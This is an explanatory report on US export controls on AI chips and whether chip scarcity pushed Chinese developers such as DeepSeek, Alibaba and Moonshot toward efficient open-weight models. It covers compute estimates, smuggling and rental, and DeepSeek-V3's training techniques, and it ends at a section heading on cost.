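# Chip Scarcity and China's Efficient Open-Weight AI Models

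## The chip controls, the Chinese developers and the claim in dispute

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have since released AI models that perform close to the best American ones and that anyone can download for free. The developers say these models cost little to train. Many commentators argue that the controls caused a chip shortage that forced Chinese developers to become more efficient, and that the cheap, free models that resulted have spread around the world. If so, a policy that American officials adopted partly to limit who holds dangerous AI capability has helped to spread it.

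### Weights, training and what "open" means

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026).

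Training is the process of setting those numbers. The developer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. Training a large model takes thousands of chips weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of the chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. One request takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but a popular service answers millions a day, and the bottleneck is often how fast a chip can read the weights from its memory. People in the field call computing power for either purpose "compute" and measure it in operations (FLOP), chip-hours, or number of chips.

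A chip shortage does not necessarily hurt training and inference equally. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, a July 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models but may have made them harder to serve at scale. DeepSeek restricted access to its service after releasing its R1 model in January 2025, presumably because it had too few chips for inference. This explanation is a guess from outside the company, but an executive at Tencent's cloud business also warned that a lack of advanced chips could limit inference or raise its price.

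Most leading American models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer or a licensed host, and the weights stay on those companies' computers. A closed model can therefore become unavailable overnight. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer cannot switch off these copies because they are on machines it does not control.

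Many people reserve "open source" for models whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights, which few do, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). The Chinese models at issue are open-weight, though the press often calls them open-source. Their licences differ. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 on terms that limited large-scale commercial use, and R1 a month later under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights.

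### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences. Before 2022 BIS had mostly acted against particular companies. It put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, on its Entity List, a register of firms that need a licence to receive controlled American goods, and in 2020 it extended US controls to any manufacturer in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei. In October 2022 it imposed controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them for buyers in China generally.

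The first rule left a gap because it restricted chips partly by how fast they could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, therefore made versions of its A100 and H100 for China with that speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. These were the A800 and the H800, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

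On 17 October 2023 BIS closed the gap by replacing link speed with performance density as a test, as lawyers explained in *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, on Mondaq. The new thresholds used a chip's total processing performance (roughly, its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles) and that figure divided by the chip's area. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia responded in November with the H20, an H100 with fewer cores but fast memory, which made it poor for training but good for inference.

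In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned to China's capacity to make its own advanced chips. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) tied that capacity to weapons and to AI with military uses. BIS placed country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, and lengthened the list of restricted chipmaking equipment. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, counts eight major changes in all. BIS also added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

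On 15 January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing worldwide. The United States and 18 partner countries were exempt. Most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import, and licenses for China, Russia and a few others were to be refused by default. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not those of open-weight models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed it only in November 2026, as the National Law Review explains in *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), though many accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the rescission.

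In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a rival chip from AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the H20, and Beijing reportedly urged companies to avoid it. From then on, China's own actions, as well as US controls, contributed to the scarcity.

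President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, officials decide case by case whether to license sales of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and a chip's sales to China may not exceed half of its sales to American users. Officials still presume refusal for stronger chips and for any sale to a Chinese-owned company outside China. Tang and Tran, in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), judge that H200 sales help Chinese firms make up their shortfall for training frontier models (the most capable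 models of the day), at least in the short term.

Chinese firms' remaining option was to rent chips in foreign data centres. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But in November 2026 BIS required a licence for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

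The table sets out the chips that recur in the argument.

| Chip | What it is | Position for buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Nvidia's main data-centre chips of 2020 and 2022 | Licence needed since October 2022; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| A800, H800 | The same chips with slower links, made for China | Free to buy until October 2023 |
| H20 | Cut-down H100 that suits inference | Free to buy from late 2023 to April 2025; BIS approved licensed sales in August 2025 |
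| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | Presumption of refusal until January 2026; case-by-case review since |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Nvidia's next generation | Presumption of refusal |
| Huawei Ascend | China's leading home-made AI chip | On sale in China, but BIS warned in May 2025 that its use breaches US controls |

Analysts often convert a mixed stock of such chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last column covers only lawful purchase, not possession or use. For example, Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Blackwell B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that China Telecom uses.

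### The developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng founded both companies and paid for DeepSeek from the fund's profits. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and the success of its R1 model in January 2025 led Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any American company had before. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, funds its Qwen models from its own business and has released most of them as open weights, in many sizes.

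Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) makes the GLM series. Both began as startups funded by outside investors, and both publish the weights of their flagship models. MiniMax, another startup with outside investors, also releases open-weight models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, funds its open-weight MiMo models from its main business.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has released the weights of some of its Hunyuan models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has released the weights of a few models but keeps its most capable ones closed. It also trains large internal systems to recommend videos.

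Compute is scarcer for some of these companies than for others. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have more limited computing power and concentrate on a single flagship model, while Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole family of models. The American company Meta pioneered the open release of large models, but Woodward and Rogoyski now name Moonshot and Alibaba among the leaders.

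### The claim, link by link

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings put the core of the claim in three words: "Scarcity fosters innovation." Engineers with unlimited chips feel little pressure to use them well, ran the argument in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), whereas engineers at DeepSeek knew that they could not simply fill more buildings with hardware. The commentary made this conditional on DeepSeek's cost figures proving accurate. The full claim adds several steps to that core:

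1. The controls made AI chips scarce for Chinese developers.
2. Scarcity led the developers to get more capability out of each unit of compute.
3. Scarcity also led them to publish their weights.
4. People around the world took up the published models.
5. That use gives dangerous capabilities to states, groups or individuals who would otherwise lack them, which is what proliferation means here.

The conclusion needs all five of these links to hold, and any one can fail while the others hold. If, for illustration, each link had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold would be about 17%.

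The first link is weaker the more chips developers got anyway, by stockpiling, buying the downgraded versions, smuggling or renting. Critics of the controls rarely notice that this is a problem for their own argument. A Brookings commentary complained of a robust black market and easy remote access to chips abroad, but also credited the controls with a scarcity severe enough to change how engineers work. Both can be partly true, but the more access developers had to chips despite the controls, the less the controls can explain their efficiency.

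Developers might also have economised on compute without any controls, since it costs money everywhere. Meinhardt and colleagues link Chinese developers' preference for mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the weights, to the chip limits. They also note that the French company Mistral had used the design before DeepSeek's best-known releases. Some of the apparent savings may come from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In that case, the stronger model's developer has paid part of the cost.

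Baidu's history counts against the third link. The search company faced the same chip controls as other Chinese developers but kept its flagship models closed until June 2025, so scarcity alone does not produce open release. The last two links are also open to question. Download counts are a poor measure of use, few people own the hardware needed to run a model with trillions of weights, and a widely used model spreads a dangerous capability only if it has one.

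Some views fall between accepting the chain and rejecting it. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the Biden administration's chip policy largely a failure, and much of its complaint was about the harm to American firms shut out of the Chinese market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more mildly that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI. One can accept that and still think the controls worth having, which is roughly the position of the AI Frontiers commentary. It grants that Chinese developers found ways around their hardware limits but holds that the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have given the United States a commanding lead in AI hardware. Sanders, a defender of the controls quoted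 in The Cipher Brief, maintains that even with smuggling at its present level they "impose a large differential cost on China's AI development".

Chinese developers say the scarcity of chips hurts them. Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who in November 2026 described the new limits on renting, together with American firms' efforts to block distillation, as a "total lockdown" in the short term. These complaints support the first link but don't settle the second, since a shortage can hurt a company and still make it more efficient. They are also evidence against a stronger thesis that often accompanies the claim, Brookings's suggestion that the controls may be accelerating China's progress in AI.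 For that to be true, Chinese developers would have to be further ahead now than they would have been with all the chips they wanted, and their greater efficiency doesn't show that they are.

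## How much computing power Chinese developers had, and where it came from

Chinese developers have had much less compute than their American rivals, in large part because of the chip controls. But the controls never cut them off entirely, and by late 2026 Chinese companies had access to several million H100-equivalents, mostly on chips designed by American companies. The shortage also began later than is usually thought, because Nvidia could legally sell China chips nearly as good as its best until October 2023.

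### The size of the stock

In April 2026, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented. It converted each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. The total was about 2.8 million, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, instead estimated how much compute the country's AI workloads needed, and also came to about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after they had finished, so their agreement is some evidence for the figure, though the second writer admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

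The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put the figure at 4.6 million in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. ServerNews, a Russian technology site that relayed the South China Morning Post's account of the model, lists the same kinds of supply that ChinaTalk counted. Most of the rise from 2.8 million could be real growth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects Huawei to make nearly 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and ChinaTalk calculates that foreign data centres with probable Chinese tenants added about 0.7 million between January and October. ChinaTalk's newer model, from November, implies a total near 6 million, since it puts rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about a fifth of the total. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

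Chinese sources usually measure computing power in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second), which makes their figures hard to compare with other measures. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast of 2,576.5 exaflops for the year from the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. The forecast is therefore equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s if it counts 8-bit operations, or 2.6 million if it counts 16-bit operations.

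The size of the American lead also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That sevenfold lead is based on where the chips are located, and it would shrink if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad counted as Chinese. IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 is for training compute. People often omit that qualification. For example, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes on AI risk, gives the 16-fold figure for AI computing power in general.

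The training gap is probably wider, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place and many of China's chips are in smaller clusters. If all the rented compute is suitable for frontier training, ChinaTalk's November figures imply that about two-fifths of China's compute is unsuitable. Many of the chips inside China also work well for running models but poorly for training them.

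Comparisons of production give even larger ratios. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of the American total, a ratio between 50 and 100 to 1. These figures describe the position China would be in if it had only Huawei's chips, but it has had many others.

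### Legal imports and DeepSeek's stockpile

Lawful purchases are the best-documented source, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The table gives rounded figures for the main chips in ChinaTalk's April count.

| Chip | When Chinese firms could buy it freely | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
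| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | Late 2023 to April 2025 | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The total is a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents. The H800 row matters most for the argument about efficiency. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, and for a year Chinese companies could buy as many as Nvidia would sell them. The first round of controls therefore slowed the links between chips but did little to limit how much raw computing power a Chinese developer could buy.

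Measuring chips in H100 equivalents understates the H20's usefulness for running models (inference). Because the H20 has little arithmetic power, 1.5 million of them count as fewer than 250,000 H100s. But it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, which is reasonable for inference, the legal total would be about 1.7 million. From late 2023 to early 2025, Chinese firms could therefore legally buy plenty of capacity for running models but much less for training them.

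By mid-2022, before any country-wide controls, DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites the Financial Times for these figures and adds that such investments set High-Flyer apart from most Chinese companies. DeepSeek was one of the best-equipped firms in the country when scarcity began, although people cite it as the product of scarcity. Its stock of chips was still small by American standards, since 10,000 A100s equal only about 3,200 H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate.

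Outsiders dispute how many chips DeepSeek added after that. It trained its language model on H800s, and it could not lawfully have bought more of them than the 116,000 that Nvidia sold to the whole country. There is better information about 2026, because a transcript leaked of a July session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports Liang as saying that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is something like 10,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic was using more than a hundred times as much at the end of 2025, if ChinaTalk's estimate is right. The Huawei chips are only part of what DeepSeek has. Cunningham thinks they could handle its current inference and much of its fine-tuning after initial training,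 but that the company still appears to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling are far less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts from court cases and press investigations into chips that left the legitimate supply chain, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowers that total to account for allegations that may be false and raises it to account for undiscovered cases, assuming that investigators and reporters have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips.

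The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Reporters have counted dozens of vendors, each of whom might sell from a couple of hundred to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying vendors by sales, and adding an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports, gives a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the court and press cases. Both methods estimate the same total, because each smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer, so it is reassuring that the results roughly agree.

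The underlying evidence is thin, though. Two cases supply almost nine-tenths of the chips in the court and press reports. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, but the indictment explicitly describes only about $510 million of it as reaching China. In the other, according to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported some 50,000 more Nvidia chips than its data centres hold, and nobody has shown where the missing chips are.

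Trade records support the view that the volume is large. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Records that name individual chips account for much less. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched six months of Chinese government records and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, at universities and research institutes. She also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Kondi says her count almost certainly understates the traffic because it includes only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

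Epoch AI describes its median estimate of smuggled compute as roughly a third of China's total, but that total leaves out rented chips. ChinaTalk includes rented chips and assumes that fewer of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. Its median is 452,000, or about a sixth of the total. By either estimate, smugglers brought in about as much compute as all lawful imports, or more, including the most powerful chips, which no Chinese company could buy openly. Epoch AI notes that resale prices for smuggled chips can be one and a half times to twice the manufacturer's price.

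### Rented chips

Renting was lawful until November 2026, and it gave Chinese developers their best access to the newest hardware. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were on the commercial rental market. IFP put the number China rented at about 1 million in 2026. ChinaTalk estimated in April that rented chips made up more than a third of all Chinese compute, and lowered that to a fifth in November. In the November model, however, rented chips make up a third of the compute that could train a frontier model, because foreign data centres hold them in large clusters.

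About 94% of the tracked overseas compute with probable Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to ChinaTalk's analysis of Epoch's data. Customers can use the chips remotely, but moving the data there can be slow. 80,000 Hours reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet to the roughly 300 servers they had rented could have taken months.

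Developers do not have equal access to this pool of computing power. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes this company is ByteDance, which keeps its most capable models closed and needs many chips to recommend videos. National totals therefore overstate the computing power that open-weight developers had, perhaps by a lot.

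Some of those developers seem to have used restricted chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, concluded from a technical analysis that six leading models from four Chinese companies show distinctive signs of Blackwell chips, which the companies could only have rented or smuggled. Moonshot faces the more specific accusation that it trained partly on restricted American chips in third countries such as Thailand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a secondary summary on a markets website, reports that China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3 remains unproven. Moonshot would not have needed an enormous cluster. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips could complete K3's main training run in about five days, so 5,000 could do it in about fifty. But he had to assume how much text Moonshot used, and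 he adds that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a development programme's total compute.

### Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) independently reached a very similar result, estimating that even on generous assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

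Much of this output depended on foreign parts. Analysts who took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* estimated that Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies was equivalent to about a million H100s. But the dies need high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Epoch calculates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory will go into only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips of 2026. The rest will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or a slower substitute.

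Chinese AI chips compare better with Nvidia's at inference than at training. In Cunningham's model, an Nvidia GB300 has about three times the inference throughput of a Huawei Ascend 950 but eight to ten times its training throughput, because training needs more arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Training on Chinese chips is still possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, though nobody outside the company can verify it, and ranks the model well below the frontier.

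Chinese chips mattered much less for the models of 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI observed that China's top developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, still relied primarily on Nvidia chips.

### Signs of shortage, and of surplus

Liang's 2024 complaint that DeepSeek lacked chips, not money, is the best-known statement from inside a Chinese developer. Executives who sell chips have said otherwise. In August 2025 Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported one executive's claim that Huawei and its Chinese peers had largely overcome the American limits on compute. Liang had an interest in emphasising the shortage and Huawei in playing it down, so companies' behaviour is better evidence than either statement. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* recounts that Moonshot came close to its server limit after launching Kimi K3 and stopped taking new subscriptions while it added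 capacity. A company that turns away paying customers is short of compute, although American companies sometimes run short too.

There is also evidence of surplus computing power. In October 2024, two months before DeepSeek released V3, The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described a glut of AI data centres in China, many of them far from the technology hubs, with weak demand and mismatched chips. It cited a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processing capacity. That figure is for ordinary processors, not AI chips, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. A surplus of scattered, mismatched chips can also exist alongside a shortage of large clusters. Still, the glut suggests that some of the scarcity was China's own doing. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly lists the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies among the wasteful parts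 of Chinese industrial policy.

### Rules, money and Beijing

A lack of money can cause a shortage as easily as a ban can, and Chinese developers have had much less money than American ones. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections for 2026 of about $764 billion in capital spending by the five largest American cloud and internet companies, against about $102 billion by Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. That ratio of seven and a half to one is so close to the sevenfold gap in installed compute that money might seem to explain the whole gap, with no effect from the controls.

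Chinese companies would have spent more on computing power if they could have bought the chips they wanted. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure reported by ChinaTalk, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese firms used abroad. Buyers also paid up to twice the normal price for chips on the grey market, which suggests that export rules, rather than a lack of money, kept them out of the ordinary market.

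Startups are more constrained by capital than the giants are. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and no export licence from Washington would have closed that gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan named access to both compute and capital as constraints on the industry. Capital has recently become easier to find. Moonshot's latest round reached $3.5 billion, and DeepSeek, which had been funded by High-Flyer's profits, sought institutional investors for the first time in July 2026.

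The Chinese government has also added to the shortage. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025 because of the American licence requirement. When Washington relented, Beijing restricted the imports itself. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calculated that the January 2026 rule could let in more than twice as many H200s as the chips Chinese manufacturers would make that year, but Chinese customs officials at first blocked them, TIME reports. To protect the domestic chip industry, Beijing also told AI companies to hold off buying. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero and says that domestic vendors face pressure to cover up to 80% of demand. Chinese firms responded by buying more than a million Nvidia gaming and graphics cards in 2026, which fall just under the American limits, and using them for AI.

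The shortage of H200s in 2026 is largely Beijing's choice, though Washington is still responsible for the shortage of Blackwells. Beijing began contributing to the shortage only in the second half of 2025, months after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. Any shortage DeepSeek's engineers faced when they built those models therefore came from the American rules or from High-Flyer's budget, and Liang has said that the budget was never the problem.

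## How the models were made cheaper to train and run

A language model relies on its hardware for arithmetic to multiply its inputs by its weights, memory to hold the weights and the text so far, and bandwidth to move numbers between chips or between a chip and its memory. Chinese developers have published methods for using less of each, sometimes by using more of another. This section starts with DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 because the company described its training in detail and used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China.

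### Using a small part of the model at a time

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process each token (a word or piece of a word), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It does this through a design called mixture-of-experts. Each of V3's 61 layers has an attention part, which lets a token draw on earlier tokens in the text, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms each token separately. The feed-forward networks contain nearly all the weights. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek split the feed-forward network into 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores.

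V3's design reduces the arithmetic needed for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, needs about eleven times as much arithmetic per token as V3, and DeepSeek reports that V3 performs better overall. A model of V3's size that used all its weights would need about eighteen times as much, but that comparison overstates the saving, because such a model wouldn't have to be so large to match V3. The design doesn't save memory, since any token might need any expert and all 671 billion weights must therefore be loaded.

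Experts also need roughly equal amounts of work, or some chips sit idle while others fall behind. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a large penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, adding a small number to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered that number if the expert had received too many tokens and raised it if the expert had received too few.

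DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, which creates a lot of traffic between machines. Chips in the same machine exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, at about 160 gigabytes per second, while chips in different machines use InfiniBand, a data-centre network, at about 50 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek therefore allowed each token to go to at most four machines. The token crosses the slower network once for each machine, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips. If a token's eight experts were scattered at random, it would need a little over five machines on average. The limit therefore cuts traffic on the slower network by about a quarter on average, and by half in the worst case.

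### Remembering less about each token

A model uses all the earlier tokens to generate the next one. Recomputing what it needs from them each time would be slow, so the chip stores two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information it contributes. This key-value cache grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to reread it for every new token, so it takes up both memory and bandwidth.

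V3 has 128 attention heads, parallel copies of the attention mechanism that each weigh the earlier tokens differently. In the standard design, the model stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, already used in V2, instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which learned matrices recover the keys and values of all 128 heads. Another 64 numbers record the token's position, for a total of 576.

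The cache is therefore 57 times smaller than in the textbook design. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes instead of about 510. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. But many developers had already moved away from the textbook design by letting groups of heads share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on V3's successor, describes eight such groups as a common configuration. That configuration stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's compressed version. DeepSeek says the compressed version performs about as well as the textbook one. The smaller cache helps mostly at inference.

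### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

Developers had mostly trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Chips of the H100's generation can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory and bandwidth. However, an 8-bit number can take at most 256 different values, and the resulting rounding errors can spoil a long training run.

DeepSeek had to control two kinds of error from using 8-bit numbers. The first arose because software normally scales a whole block of numbers to fit the range that 8 bits can represent, so a single extreme value pushes the others in its block towards zero. DeepSeek used much smaller blocks, with a separate scaling factor for every 128 intermediate results and for every 128-by-128 square of weights. The second came from the chip, which keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one of DeepSeek's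 tests, this produced errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the running total to more precise 32-bit circuits after every 128 products.

DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens. The training loss, which measures how wrong the predictions are, stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek kept attention, the router and some other parts of V3 at higher precision, so the full run gained less than the theoretical factor of two. It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers and returned the results as 16-bit numbers, which cut that traffic by a quarter.

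*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024), a study of low-precision training, interprets DeepSeek's custom code as a sign that earlier 8-bit methods were not stable enough to save money. It calls for more rigorous tests of whether new methods match 16-bit training across a range of models and tasks.

### Calculating while the data travels

NVLink runs at 400 gigabytes per second on the H800 and 900 on the H100, according to DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). These are peak speeds that count both directions, while the 160 above is roughly what DeepSeek gets in one direction. DeepSeek put eight InfiniBand cards in each eight-chip machine to partly compensate for the slower NVLink.

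DeepSeek also avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits individual matrix multiplications between chips. The chips must then combine their partial results in every layer, which is inefficient over slow links. DeepSeek instead divided the layers into 16 consecutive groups on different chips, with data passing from one group to the next. To fit the model in memory without tensor parallelism, it had to save memory elsewhere, for example by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them.

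Sending data between experts still took about as long as the arithmetic, so chips that waited for every transfer would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek's solution was a schedule called DualPipe. Training consists of forward passes, in which the model makes predictions, and backward passes, which work out how to change the weights. DualPipe breaks both into small steps and pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while the other's data travels. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the communication overlaps with calculation, which would make training up to twice as fast as if the chips waited. DualPipe also shortens the idle periods while the assembly line fills and empties. With 16 stages and a backward pass that takes twice as long as a forward one, DeepSeek's formula gives about a third as much of this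 idle time as a standard schedule.

The overlap uses processing capacity and memory. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15%, for moving data. Its engineers wrote some of the communication code in PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, to use the hardware more efficiently. Each chip also held two copies of its share of the weights, because DualPipe feeds data in from both ends of the pipeline. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this duplication was unnecessary, and a later modification removes it.

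### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

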